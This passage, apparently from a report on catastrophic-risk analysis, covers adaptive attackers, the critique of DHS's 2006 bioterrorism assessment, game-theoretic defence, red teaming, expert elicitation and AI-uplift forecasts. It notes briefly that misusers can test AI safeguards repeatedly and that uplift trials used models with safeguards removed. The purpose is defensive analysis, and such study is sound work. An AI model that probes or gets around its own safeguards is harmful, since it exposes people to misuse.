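Carlucci and colleagues accept that different analysts would probably draw different diagrams and find different dangers. They argue that the diagram puts these judgements on paper, where others can check them. An engineer who knows the plant could notice that the diagram leaves out the manager, which would be harder to spot in a list of concerns from a meeting. But this works only if someone with that knowledge reviews the diagram, and outsiders studying an AI company may not know how its staff really work.

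A diagram of the organisation also does not show how an AI model makes its decisions. *RL-STPA* (2026) adapts the method for AI systems that learn by trial and error. Analysts look for dangerous scenarios by running experiments on the trained system, then retrain it and test it again. They can find behaviour they could not have predicted from any diagram, but they may miss dangers in situations they do not think to test.

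## What changes when the adversary adapts to the defence?

An attacker may study the defences first, then choose a different target, method or day. Analysts call such an attacker an adaptive adversary. Mechanical failures don't adapt in this way. For example, a pump's breakdown is not a response to whether engineers have installed a spare.

Suppose an attack on one target would kill 100 people and an attack on another would kill 90. Protecting the first target would cut the deaths there to 20. If the analyst assumes that an attacker is equally likely to strike either target, protection reduces the expected deaths per attack from 95 to 55, a benefit of 40. But an attacker who wants to kill as many people as possible and notices the protection will switch to the second target. Deaths then fall only from 100 to 90, a benefit of 10.

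Now suppose the government could instead spend the same money to reduce deaths at the second target by 80, or at both targets by 30.

| Defence | Expected deaths with fixed 50:50 odds | Deaths if the attacker picks the worst remaining target |
|---|---|---|
| None | 95 | 100 |
| Protect the first target | 55 | 90 |
| Protect the second target | 55 | 100 |
| Protect both lightly | 65 | 70 |

Lightly protecting both targets is the best way to spend the money against an attacker who adapts, though it looks like the worst if the odds of attack are treated as fixed.

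### A reactor method applied to bioterrorism

A 2004 presidential directive called on the US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) to assess biological threats every two years. The first assessment, in 2006, mainly produced a ranking of 28 biological agents by risk. According to the National Research Council's *Description and Analysis of the Department of Homeland Security's Biological Threat Risk Assessment of 2006*, DHS credited research on reactor safety as the basis for its method, which descends from the Reactor Safety Study.

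Battelle, the research organisation that did much of the work, told reviewers that the method directly extended the one for nuclear plants. In slides that DHS (2008) later released, it called the translation from reactor accidents to bioterrorism "in general straightforward". But Battelle did not use the nuclear method's fault trees, and it took its branch probabilities mostly from experts.

The event tree had 17 stages, starting with how often groups begin an attempt and ending with whether anyone detects the attack. Five were chances for defenders to stop or notice the attack, and the other 12 depended on the attackers. The full tree for a single agent could have more than 35 million routes. A typical route led to tens of thousands of deaths and had a probability of around 1 in 10 billion, even assuming the attackers had chosen that agent.

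The experts gave a probability and a range for each branch. For instance, an expert might estimate that attackers would choose a certain option 30 per cent of the time, but that the true figure could be anywhere from 10 to 50 per cent. A computer drew 500 sets of probabilities from these ranges and worked through the tree once for each. Separate models estimated the deaths at the end of each route. The final chart showed the average risk for each agent, with a range around it.

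### The National Research Council's verdict

The department asked the National Research Council to review the assessment. In 2008 the Council's committee, chaired by the decision analyst Gregory Parnell, advised the department not to base decisions on the assessment until it had corrected the problems.

One problem was the formula for repeated attacks. Suppose that after a first success, each further attack has a chance λ of getting past the defenders, and the series ends when they stop one. The expected number of successful attacks is then 1/(1 − λ), which is 10 if λ is 0.9. The assessment's formula, 1 + λ/(1 + λ)², gives about 1.25. When the committee pointed out the mistake, Battelle offered a new formula that gives 91. The committee recommended dropping this stage because after one attack the country would change its defences, and the other probabilities in the tree would be out of date.

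The committee also considered the ranges around the probabilities unnecessary. If the chance of a branch is equally likely to be 0.2 or 0.4, the expected number of deaths is the same as if it were 0.3. Replacing a range with its average fails when one unknown affects several stages at once, as in the earlier example of an AI model of uncertain usefulness. But the department had sampled the uncertainties independently, so this shortcut would have produced the same average results with much less work.

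A third criticism was that the department had "normalized" its results, dividing each agent's risk by the total for all 28 so that the figures added up to 1. Suppose three agents have expected losses of 60, 30 and 10 deaths a year, which gives normalized risks of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. If a new detector cut every loss by two-thirds, the normalized risks would stay the same, and the detector would appear to have no effect. The committee never learned what total the department had divided by, so it could not recover the original figures or check them.

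The committee's main objection was that the assessment required experts to state in advance how likely terrorists were to make each choice, as if these choices were equipment failures. The committee argued that the analysis should instead calculate these probabilities from what the attackers want and what they can see of the defences. It pointed out that if a discovery completely changed the estimated effects of one agent, the 2006 model would change the estimated deaths from that agent but not the chance of terrorists choosing it.

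For these reasons the committee also advised against extending the method to chemical and radioactive threats.

### The department's reply

The department disputed most of this. In a technical review of the committee's draft, DHS (2008) admitted only one mathematical error, in the formula for repeated attacks. It said the error made no difference because the formula multiplied the frequency of attacks, and dividing by the total risk cancelled it out. That would be true if the error affected every agent equally. But in the published outline of the tree, the type of group affected both the chance of repeated attacks and the choice of target, which influenced the choice of agent. The error could therefore have shifted some of the relative risks. Outsiders cannot check because the results are classified.

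On some details the department had the better case. The committee had criticised its model of disease spread for needing data that did not exist. The department replied that in 2006 it had used this type of model for only six of the 28 agents, and that the committee had mistakenly reviewed a proposal for the 2008 assessment. It also pointed out that the committee's interim report had called the method "adequate but incomplete". The committee said it had changed its mind after reading the full assessment, but according to the department's records, the chair had received a copy months before the interim report came out.

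The department defended normalization by saying that its readers wanted it. A White House official had told the committee that relative priorities were useful to him. They can help someone decide which agent to study first, but not how much to spend on biological defence as a whole.

The department said that intelligence analysts had considered terrorists' aims before giving their probabilities. Battelle's slides partly support this, showing that the probability of attackers choosing an agent took account of how lethal it was. But these judgements were about attackers facing the defences of the time, and a planner comparing ten possible defences needs to know how attackers would respond to each.

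The department's best argument was that the committee's alternatives overcorrected by assuming that terrorists always know which choices will do the most harm. Even the US government, after years of building sophisticated models, could not always predict the effects of a biological attack. To model terrorists realistically, the department would have to estimate what they believed an attack would achieve, and it had no data on that.

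Two risk analysts, Barry Ezell and Detlof von Winterfeldt, also polled seven experts for the department. Five, including John Garrick, co-author of the risk triplet, agreed that event trees and probabilistic risk assessment were useful tools for analysing terrorism. The other two had reservations about relying on these methods alone, but wanted to supplement them rather than replace them. The poll is weak evidence about the 2006 assessment, because the experts were not necessarily familiar with it. It also contradicted the committee less than the department implied on whether event trees are useful for analysing terrorism, because the committee had recommended models of intelligent attackers "in addition to" event trees.

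By the time it replied, the department had corrected the formula for its 2008 assessment and added indirect economic losses and damage to farming. It had also changed its normalization method, but still reported relative risks.

A second presidential directive, in 2007, had called for an integrated assessment of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, and the department later produced such assessments. Combining threats makes normalization a more serious problem. If analysts normalize biological and chemical risks separately, each set adds up to 1, even if one threat is a hundred times worse than the other.

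### Calculating the attacker's choice

The National Research Council's *Improving the Department of Homeland Security's Biological Threat Risk Assessment and Adding Risk Management* offers three alternatives. All three calculate what the attacker will do, but they differ in what they assume he knows.

The simplest method is to turn the event tree back into a decision tree. Wherever the attacker has a choice, the analyst removes the experts' probabilities and assumes the attacker will take the branch with the highest expected damage, which the analyst finds by working backwards from the end of the tree. Detection and technical failure remain matters of chance. In this model, the attacker knows the odds at each stage but not the outcomes in advance. The department could have kept much of its existing tree and run the new one on commercial software.

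Attacker-defender optimization adds the defender's choices. The defender first picks a set of investments *d*, the attacker sees them and picks an attack *a*, and the defender then responds with whatever measures *m* the earlier investments made possible. If D is the damage from the attack and M is the damage that the response prevents, the defender solves:

minimum over d, maximum over a, minimum over m, of D(d, a) − M(d, a, m)

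In the two-target case, which has no response after the attack, the best choice under this calculation is light protection for both targets, with a loss of 70. The model assumes the attacker knows the defences and the harm each attack would do. The committee thought it reasonable to assume that he would see the defences, because investments this large are hard to hide. The National Academies appendix on this model says students and staff at the Naval Postgraduate School had used related models in more than a hundred studies of infrastructure such as power grids. These studies show that analysts can apply the method to complicated real systems, but they do not show that terrorists choose the targets it predicts.

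The committee called this approach conservative. If the attackers have some other goal, the defender will do no worse than the calculation predicts. In the two-target case, a group might insist on the second target for symbolic reasons. Light protection at both would then limit the deaths to 60, which is better than 70, but protecting only the second target would have limited them to 10. Preparing for the worst attacker puts a limit on the loss, but it can be a poor use of money against the attackers who exist.

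Game theory studies choices whose results depend on what others choose. In its standard form, both sides know each other's options and goals, and the analyst looks for a pair of strategies where neither side could do better by changing only its own. In the two-target case, suppose the protection is a team of guards who can move between the targets each day. If they always stay at the first target, the attacker will go to the second and kill 90 people. If they choose at random, spending about 56 per cent of days at the first target, the attacker will kill 55 people on average whichever target he strikes. This holds even if he knows how often the guards are at each target, as long as he doesn't know where they are on the day he attacks.

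Defenders cannot move a vaccine stockpile around unpredictably, so unpredictability is less useful for some defences than for others. The committee did not know how long its game-theory model would take to run on a problem of realistic size.

### When the attacker's knowledge is uncertain

If the defender in the two-target case protected the first target in secret, the attacker would still strike there, and 20 people would die. The protection would then prevent 80 deaths, compared with 10 if the attacker knew about it.

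The government may be unsure whether it can keep the secret. If *q* is the chance that the attacker finds out, concentrating on the first target leads to 90q + 20(1 − q) expected deaths, or 20 + 70q. Light protection for both targets leads to 70 deaths whether he finds out or not. The government should therefore concentrate on the first target if it thinks the chance of discovery is below about 71 per cent, and otherwise protect both.

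Adversarial risk analysis extends this reasoning to what the defender does not know about the attacker. *Adversarial Risk Analysis* (Rios Insua, Rios and Banks, 2009) describes the method as a combination of statistical risk analysis and game theory. The defender models the attacker's decision as the attacker might see it, then assigns probabilities to the attacker's possible goals, resources and beliefs. A computer can draw thousands of possible attackers from these probabilities and work out which attack each would prefer. If 30 per cent of them prefer a particular target, the defender gives it a 30 per cent chance of attack. When the defender considers a new defence, the computer repeats the calculation to update these probabilities.

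*An Adversarial-Risk-Analysis Approach to Counterterrorist Online Surveillance* explains that this method, unlike standard game theory, does not assume that both sides share the same knowledge. This is more realistic for a secretive group, but it requires more guesses. Instead of estimating the chance of an attack directly, experts have to estimate what the attackers value and believe, which is information the department said it did not have. The attacker may also be trying to predict the defender, who is trying to predict the attacker, so the analyst has to stop this chain of predictions at some point.

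*Intelligent Adversary Risk Analysis* (Parnell, Smith and Moxley, 2010) combines several of these ideas in a model of bioterrorism. As in the optimization model, the defender invests, the attacker chooses an attack, and the defender responds. Detection, the success of the attack and its consequences are uncertain. Analysts can use the model to calculate the risk with and without each investment, which they could not do with the 2006 ranking. But its data are only illustrative, so the paper shows how the calculation works but does not estimate the real risk.

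### Can experts simply revise the odds?

Two defenders of event trees, Ezell and von Winterfeldt, suggested in their 2008 note for the department that experts could account for adaptation by estimating the odds of attack for the present defences, then estimating them again if the defences change. In *Probabilistic Risk Analysis and Terrorism Risk* (2010), Ezell and colleagues argued that all probabilities depend on what the analyst currently knows, and that terrorism is not fundamentally different from natural or engineered systems in this respect.

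This would work reasonably well in the two-target case. After the government protects the first target, experts might change the odds from 50:50 to 10:90. The expected loss would then be 0.1 × 20 + 0.9 × 90 = 83, so they would put the benefit at 12, close to the figure of 10 for an attacker who always switches targets. But they would need new odds for each possible defence. With thousands of branches and dozens of defences, nobody is likely to do this thoroughly.

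Brown and Cox (2011), in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*, argued that even careful revision could fail, because attackers who learn of the analysis may change their plans in response. Suppose experts rank five possible attacks by likelihood. An attacker might avoid the top two, expecting strong defences, and the bottom two, expecting them to fail. He would then choose the third, and the attacks the experts thought most likely would not happen.

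Keeping the analysis secret does not solve the problem if the attacker can learn things the defender doesn't know. In another of Brown and Cox's examples, everyone agrees that attack A has a 30 per cent chance of success and attack B 60 per cent. Either would kill a million people if it succeeded. The defender can cut the deaths from one attack to 100,000, or the deaths from both to 200,000. Since B is more likely to succeed, the attacker seems certain to choose it, so protecting only against B looks best.

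But suppose the attacker can find out beforehand whether B will work. There is a 60 per cent chance that it will, in which case he will use it. Otherwise he will try A, which has a 30 per cent chance of success. On average, protection against B alone would save 540,000 lives (0.6 × 900,000), and protection against both would save 576,000 (0.6 × 800,000 + 0.4 × 0.3 × 800,000). The defender chose the wrong defence, even though his probabilities were correct given what he knew, because the attacker would know more when choosing how to attack.

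If the attacker in this example can research both attacks, the chance of a successful attack is 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.6, or 72 per cent, compared with 60 per cent if he can do no research. Brown and Cox claim that the defender is safest in this case, because the attacker will give up when neither attack would work. He would make fewer attempts, but he would abandon only those that were going to fail anyway.

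Records of past attacks can also mislead defenders. Brown and Cox invented a history in which type B attacks succeeded more often than type A for both elite and ordinary attackers. Elite attackers succeeded 50 per cent of the time with A and 91 per cent with B, while ordinary attackers succeeded 5 per cent of the time with A and 10 per cent with B. But because elite attackers nearly always used A, 46 per cent of all type A attacks succeeded and only 11 per cent of type B. A defender who saw only these overall rates would naturally strengthen the defences against A. If that pushed both groups towards B, each group's success rate would roughly double.

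When analysts cannot tell what the attacker knows, Brown and Cox recommend robust optimization. The analyst lists every set of attack probabilities consistent with the evidence, then chooses the defence whose worst expected loss across those sets is smallest. They would also put more effort into making systems such as power grids recover quickly, because that helps whatever the attacker does.

Ezell replied that Brown and Cox had only repackaged limitations that he and his colleagues had identified earlier. In *Making Terrorism Risk Analysis Less Harmful and More Useful*, Brown and Cox (2011) answered that he had not dealt with any of their technical points or examples. Both sides were continuing an earlier dispute. Gerald Brown had served on the National Research Council committee, and one of Ezell's co-authors, Steve Bennett, had managed the department's assessment. The invented examples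 show that fixed or badly informed odds can lead to the wrong defence, but neither side settled how often this has happened in practice.

### Red teaming

In red teaming, people play the attackers and try to defeat the defences. The National Research Council committee wanted the players to immerse themselves in the enemy's culture, tactics and beliefs. A second group may play the defenders. The players know only what they have learned or what the organisers tell them, so they can make mistakes, argue among themselves and come up with plans that no formula would produce.

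The committee distinguished this from an ordinary emergency exercise. TOPOFF 3, at the time the most comprehensive terrorism response exercise, tested how officials reacted to attacks the organisers had scripted. Nobody playing an attacker could change the plan after seeing the defenders' response.

Red teaming is fairly cheap, and the committee recommended it as a check on the scenarios that the department's model ranked highest. If a red team given the same resources never chose those scenarios, the department would have a reason to recheck its probabilities. But a red team that finds a way in does not show how likely real attackers are to use it, or whether money would be better spent fixing another weakness. One team's failure to get in is also weak evidence of safety, since another might succeed. Organisers can repeat the exercise with different players to see how much the results vary.

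### Comparing the methods

| Method | What the attacker knows | What the analyst gets |
|---|---|---|
| Event tree with experts' odds | Whatever the experts had in mind | A probability for each scenario |
| Decision tree | The odds at each stage and the likely damage | The attack with the highest expected damage |
| Attacker-defender optimization | The defences and the damage each attack would do | The defence with the smallest worst-case loss |
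| Game theory | Both sides' options and goals, but not the defender's hidden moves | Strategies that neither side can improve on alone |
| Adversarial risk analysis | Uncertain; the analyst gives probabilities to the possibilities | Odds of attack that change with the defences |
| Red teaming | What the players know or can find out | Weaknesses that the defenders had overlooked |

The best assumption about how much an attacker knows differs between hazards. Guards at a nuclear site can vary their patrols, and an attacker may get only one chance to test them. A group planning a biological attack may know about a country's vaccines but have little idea how well its own plan would work. Someone trying to misuse a public AI model can test its safeguards many times and see within seconds whether each attempt succeeded. Assuming a well-informed attacker is therefore more reasonable when planning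 an AI model's safeguards than when estimating the harm from a biological attack.

*A Comparative Analysis of PRA and Intelligent Adversary Methods for Counterterrorism Risk Management* (Merrick and Parnell, 2011) compares event trees, Bayesian networks (diagrams of variables linked by conditional probabilities), decision trees, game theory and combinations of these on one problem, screening shipping containers for radioactive material. Merrick and Parnell found it hard to judge the odds of an attacker's choices directly, especially when he might respond to the screening. Methods that modelled his decision broke this judgement into smaller parts and showed how the risk changed when the defender acted. The example was illustrative, so it could not show which method best predicts what real smugglers do.

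Analysts may also be able to look for direct evidence of attackers' plans. *Outthinking the Terrorists* considers computer searches of intelligence reports alongside expert estimates and models of adaptive attackers. Such searches could show that a group had changed its target after a new defence appeared, but only if the reports contained some trace of the group's plans.

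## Where do the probabilities come from, and how far can they be trusted?

Event trees, fault trees and models of adaptive attackers all need probabilities. Analysts can get these from records of past incidents, experiments or people's judgement, but for the worst catastrophes they mostly have to rely on judgement.

### Incident records

Records work best for things that happen often and under similar conditions, such as pump failures. For something that has never happened, a record can only set an upper limit on its probability. If an event has not occurred in *n* independent trials, an analyst can be 95 per cent confident that its chance per trial is below roughly 3/*n*. For eighty years without a nuclear attack, that limit is about 4 per cent a year.

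Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, say that the lack of recent biological attacks limits how well risk models can be checked. They found too little data to check a risk model for most harms from AI. There is more data on cybercrime, and they cite one analysis that drew on more than 12,000 incidents in which attackers used AI.

Even a long list of incidents may not be enough to estimate a probability, because it usually leaves out failed attempts. Thirty successful attacks would mean a success rate of 10 per cent if there were 300 attempts, but only 1 per cent if there were 3,000. The list also leaves out any attack that nobody noticed.

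### Experiments

An experiment can measure one step of a scenario directly. For AI, researchers mostly want to measure uplift, which is how much a tool increases an actor's chance of success or the harm done. They give some people the tool, withhold it from others, and compare the results.

In an early study of this kind, published by RAND in 2024, teams playing the attackers planned a biological attack, some using only the internet and others also using an AI language model. Experts judged how workable the plans were and found no statistically significant difference between the two groups. The study is now mainly of historical interest, since the models were much weaker than today's. It also tested planning, which is easier than laboratory work.

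In mid-2025 Active Site, a nonprofit that evaluates AI in biology, ran a randomised trial in a real laboratory. Hong and colleagues published it in February 2026. The 153 participants, all novices, had eight weeks, all the necessary materials and very little instruction. One group could use the internet, and the other could also use several AI models, some with their biological safeguards removed. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift from LLMs?* (Parry, Williams and colleagues) reports that 5.2 per cent of the AI group completed all three core tasks, compared with 6.6 per cent of the internet group. The difference was not statistically significant.

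Those percentages fit four successes among 77 people and five among 76, which are too few for a precise comparison. By a standard approximation, the 95 per cent interval for the ratio of the two success rates runs from about 0.2 to 2.8, so AI access might have cut the success rate by four-fifths or nearly tripled it. The trial would have needed about 430 people in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a rise in the success rate from 5 to 10 per cent.

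The trial did rule out a very large effect. If AI had enabled a quarter of the novices to finish, about 19 of the 77 would have done so. But this result applies only to novices using mid-2025 models, and only to one part of an attack. The participants did not have to obtain materials or avoid the police, and the trial could not show whether AI would lead more people to try. As of October 2026, nobody appeared to have published a comparable laboratory trial with 2026 models.

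### Asking experts

Expert elicitation is a formal procedure for obtaining and combining experts' probability estimates. Experts give numbers because people interpret the same words differently. Before the 1961 Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba, American military chiefs put the chance of success at 30 per cent but told President Kennedy that it was "a fair chance". He reportedly thought the odds were favourable. *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?* (Williams, Karger and colleagues, 2024) describes this episode and cites a survey in which readers took "a real possibility" to mean anything from 20 to 80 per cent.

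In a Delphi exercise, experts write down their estimates and reasons separately. A facilitator then shows everyone the answers without names, so that a senior person's view does not carry extra weight, and the experts revise their estimates in private. The exercise may have several rounds.

Suppose four experts put the chance that guards would notice an intruder at 10, 20, 30 and 80 per cent. The fourth explains that the site has just installed a sensor the others did not know about. In the second round they answer 50, 50, 60 and 80 per cent, and the median rises from 25 to 55 per cent. These experts moved closer together because they learned something. But experts may also converge because people dislike disagreeing with the group, so agreement after several rounds is weak evidence of accuracy.

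Some facilitators also set test questions to which they already know the answers. An expert might give ranges for ten quantities, each wide enough that she is 90 per cent sure it contains the true value. About nine of the ten ranges should contain it. If only five do, she is probably overconfident, since an expert whose ranges were right 90 per cent of the time would do that badly only about once in 600 tests. A method developed by the mathematician Roger Cooke gives more weight in the final estimate to experts who do better on the test questions. The scoring also rewards narrow ranges, because otherwise an expert could pass by giving uselessly wide ones.

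The questions used to test an expert's judgement need to resemble the one the expert will be asked to answer. This is possible for pump failures, but experts on nuclear war can be tested only on easier questions, such as those about last year's missile tests, and skill at those may not carry over.

### Pooling the answers

How analysts combine the estimates can matter as much as whom they ask. If three experts put the chance of a disaster at 0.1, 1 and 10 per cent, the ordinary average is 3.7 per cent, nearly all of which comes from the highest estimate.

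An analyst can instead convert each probability to odds, p/(1 − p), multiply the three odds together and take the cube root. This is the geometric mean of the odds:

(0.001001 × 0.010101 × 0.111111)^(1/3) ≈ 0.0104

This converts back to a probability of about 1 per cent. If a government would pay for a safeguard only when the risk was above 2 per cent, the choice between the two calculations would determine whether it bought the safeguard.

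The better choice depends on why the experts disagree. If each has a different theory and all three are equally likely to be right, the chance of disaster is 3.7 per cent. If they share a theory but some overestimate the number and others underestimate it, the geometric mean is probably closer.

Low estimates can distort the geometric mean too. If the most optimistic expert changed her answer from 0.1 per cent to one in a million, the ordinary average would hardly move, but the geometric mean would fall from about 1 per cent to 0.1 per cent. An answer of zero would reduce the geometric mean to zero. Many studies avoid both problems by reporting the median, which here stays at 1 per cent however extreme the two outer estimates become, but the median doesn't show how high the highest estimate is.

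### Carrying a range through a model

Experts often give a range for each quantity, and the analyst then has to work out the range for the whole model. Suppose the number of attacks attempted in a year is equally likely to be 1, 10 or 100, and the chance of success per attempt is equally likely to be 0.1, 1 or 10 per cent. Multiplying the two quantities gives the expected number of successes a year, which ranges from 0.001 to 10 across the nine combinations. The median is 0.1 and the mean is about 1.4, roughly fourteen times the median, because the worst combination adds more to the total than the other eight together.

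A real model has too many combinations to list, so a computer samples them at random, a technique called Monte Carlo simulation. It draws one value for each quantity, calculates the result, and repeats this thousands of times. The spread of the results shows how uncertain the answer is. For AI risks, Murray and colleagues ask experts for a most likely value and a range for each quantity, fit a curve to those figures, and draw values from that curve.

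The quantities, like the stages of an attack, may depend on one another. In the example, if many attempts always coincided with a high chance of success, only three combinations would remain, and the mean would rise from 1.4 to about 3.4.

Random sampling does not improve the experts' estimates. If their ranges are too narrow, the final range will be too, however many times the computer repeats the calculation. Large models also require many estimates from experts. The 2006 bioterrorism assessment needed at least 5,448 separate probabilities for each pathogen, according to the National Research Council. At one minute per estimate, an expert would spend about 90 hours on a single pathogen.

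### One method in all three fields

The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), an American group, has used much the same method on nuclear, biological and AI risk. It asks subject experts for probabilities and written reasons, and puts the same questions to "superforecasters", people who did unusually well in earlier forecasting tournaments. Most of the evidence for superforecasters' skill comes from questions about events one to six months away.

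The Forecasting Research Institute ran its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022, with 80 experts and 89 superforecasters. They made forecasts, debated them in teams and could earn money for persuading others. According to the institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, the median expert saw a 20 per cent chance of a catastrophe killing at least a tenth of humanity by 2100, and a 6 per cent chance of extinction. The superforecasters' medians were 9 and 1 per cent.

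The two groups differed most over AI and least over nuclear war. On nuclear weapons killing a tenth of humanity by 2100, the medians were 8 per cent for experts, of whom there were only 12, and 4 per cent for superforecasters. For a natural pandemic on that scale, the superforecasters were slightly more worried, at 1 per cent compared with 0.85, as Williams reports in *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?*

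For the nuclear study, FRI and the Open Nuclear Network surveyed 110 experts and 41 superforecasters between March and August 2024. They asked how likely nuclear weapons were to kill more than 10 million people within a five-year period before 2045. The median expert said 5 per cent and the median superforecaster 1 per cent. Participants spent a median of nine hours on the two surveys. The researchers had emailed 514 experts directly, and those who took part may differ from those who did not. Very few participants came from East Asia, Eastern Europe or the Middle East, although the study covered the Korean Peninsula, China and Russia.

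*Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* (Williams, Righetti and colleagues, 2025) asked 46 experts and 22 skilled forecasters about a human-caused epidemic in 2028, deliberate or accidental, that kills more than 100,000 people.

| Study | Question | Median expert | Median superforecaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tournament, 2022 | A tenth of humanity dies in a catastrophe of any kind by 2100 | 20% | 9% |
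| Nuclear, 2024 | Nuclear weapons kill more than 10 million people by 2045 | 5% | 1% |
| AI and biology, 2025 | A human-caused epidemic kills more than 100,000 people in 2028 | 0.3% | Similar |

The questions cover different periods and different numbers of deaths, so the rows do not rank the three risks.

### Asking "what if?"

FRI also asks for conditional forecasts, which show what would change people's minds. In the nuclear study, the median expert put the chance that China would invade Taiwan by 2030 at 25 per cent, and thought an invasion would roughly double the risk of nuclear catastrophe. Someone who shared those views and had an overall estimate of 5 per cent would put the risk after an invasion at about 10 per cent. A 25 per cent chance of a 10 per cent risk is 2.5 per cent, so about half of that person's estimated risk comes from futures in which China invades.

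The median expert also estimated that a secure crisis communications network for all nuclear-armed states would cut the risk by 25 per cent, and that six policies together would halve it. Participants had to ignore anything a policy's adoption might reveal about the world, such as better relations between rivals. This is the right question for a government choosing a policy, but people may find it hard to separate a policy's own effect from what its adoption would reveal.

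In the biological study, the median expert put the yearly risk at 0.3 per cent, rising to 1.5 per cent if AI could match the best of several teams of virologists on a test of laboratory troubleshooting. The estimate was 1.25 per cent if AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus. It fell back to 0.4 per cent if AI companies protected their models against misuse and the law required DNA suppliers to screen their customers and orders.

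METR, an organisation that tests AI models, worked with FRI on a similar pilot about AI speeding up AI research (METR, 2025). The sample of eight experts and ten superforecasters was large enough to identify disagreements but too small to measure opinion reliably.

### Reasons for doubt

Some of the nuclear forecasts are inconsistent. In 2022 the median superforecaster put the chance of nuclear weapons killing a tenth of humanity (about 800 million people) by 2050 at about 1.8 per cent, or 0.06 per cent a year. In 2024 the median superforecaster gave 1 per cent for more than 10 million deaths by 2045, or about 0.05 per cent a year. The second yearly probability should have been higher, because the second question also covers much smaller wars. However, the samples were different, opinions may have changed in two years, and the difference between 0.05 and 0.06 per cent probably means very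 little.

The wording of a question can matter far more. The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) also surveyed the public about extinction, and people who answered in odds, such as "1 in 1,000", gave estimates about a million times lower than people who answered in percentages. A reader pointed out this gap in the comments on FRI's announcement, and an FRI employee replied that its size had surprised the team. He expected experts and superforecasters to be less affected but had no test to cite.

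Four months of debate did little to change either side's views. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) suggests that participants may have looked for evidence that confirmed their views, since nobody would soon prove them wrong. People who gave high estimates for one risk also tended to give high estimates for the others. This may partly reflect temperament, in which case agreement between someone's nuclear and AI estimates is not independent evidence for either.

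The make-up of the sample may also have affected the forecasts. One commenter on the tournament noted that 42 per cent of the experts and 9 per cent of the superforecasters had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, which is particularly interested in existential risk. Another noted that about half of the experts dropped out, compared with a fifth of the superforecasters.

Because most of these questions will not have answers for decades, FRI also scores people on how well they predict other participants' forecasts. In the tournament, the people who predicted others' forecasts best gave lower estimates of every risk. FRI's researchers cite evidence that this kind of scoring can produce forecasts as accurate as those made when people are rewarded for being right. But it can't expose a mistake that nearly everyone shares, because a person who predicted the mistake would score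 well.

### How the short-run forecasts turned out

By 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* found that experts and superforecasters had been about equally accurate overall, and both had been much more accurate than the public. But individual forecasters did not beat either of two simple rules, one predicting no change and the other predicting that the current trend would continue. These rules did well partly because many questions concerned unlikely events that did not happen. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy considerably, but still did not clearly beat the trend rule.

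Forecasters badly underestimated AI progress. In July 2025, AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Experts had given this an 8.6 per cent chance, and superforecasters 2.3 per cent. Across four AI benchmarks, experts gave the actual outcomes an average probability of about 25 per cent, and superforecasters about 10 per cent.

People who were more accurate on the 38 questions did not hold noticeably different views about long-run risk. The scores therefore gave FRI almost no way to tell whose views on extinction to trust, or whether the superforecasters' lower estimates of AI risk were also too low.

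Low probabilities are hard to check even when the outcomes are known quickly. Suppose one forecaster gives 1 per cent to each of 300 independent events, another gives 0.1 per cent, and none of the events happens. The chance of that result is 5 per cent if the first forecaster is right and 74 per cent if the second is. The result favours the second forecaster, but this much evidence takes 300 independent events, and we can't observe that many independent opportunities for a nuclear war.

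Forecasters have continued to underestimate AI progress. Most participants in the biological study expected that AI would not match the top virologists on the troubleshooting test until after 2030. OpenAI's o3 model had done so by April 2025, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's (FRI) summary of the study. FRI now also regularly surveys a panel of AI scientists, economists and others. In *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* (2026), it concluded from recent benchmark results that the median expert was substantially underestimating progress. FRI's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that by spring 2026 both groups expected AI to have a greater impact than they had expected nine months earlier.

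When FRI asked people to predict the results of the Active Site trial, they made the opposite mistake and overestimated how well the AI group would do. The median forecaster expected 27 per cent of that group to finish the core tasks, about five times the actual figure. Superforecasters predicted 16 per cent and the 17 virologists predicted 40 per cent. The virologists may have forgotten how hard the work is for a beginner, but Parry and colleagues caution that the groups of forecasters were small and the differences between them uncertain.

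Forecasters have tended to underestimate how well AI does on tests and overestimate how well novices do in a laboratory when they use it. These errors would push an estimate of biological risk in opposite directions, and nobody knows how far they cancel out.

A conditional forecast can also differ from the estimate people give once the condition has been met. The median expert in the biological study put the yearly risk at 1.5 per cent once AI matched the top virologists on the test. o3 had already done so by the time FRI surveyed 77 people about the Active Site trial, yet their median estimate for 2028 was 0.3 per cent, for a slightly broader kind of outbreak. The two panels were different, and some people may not have known about the test result. Still, an AI company that had used the earlier forecast to set a safety threshold would now have two estimates of nearly the same risk that differ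 fivefold.

Sixty-five people answered again after learning the trial's results. Of these, 26 lowered their estimate of the risk, 30 kept it the same and nine raised it. The median estimate fell from 0.3 to 0.2 per cent, and the range of estimates narrowed. The respondents had also seen one another's forecasts, so the trial may not have been the only reason for these changes.

Medians hide much of this uncertainty. In the first survey, a quarter of the forecasters put the risk at 0.005 per cent or less and a quarter at 1 per cent or more, a 200-fold gap. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that experts' uncertainty about their own answers accounted for about half of the total variation in forecasts, and disagreement between experts for the other half. An analyst who used only the experts' best guesses would leave out the uncertainty within each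 expert's forecast.

### Language models as stand-in experts

Few people know both AI and a particular danger well, and those few have little time. Murray and colleagues therefore explore using language models to supply estimates, after comparing the models' answers with those of human experts. A model can answer thousands of questions in an afternoon, so a tree with 5,448 probabilities would be much less work to fill in.

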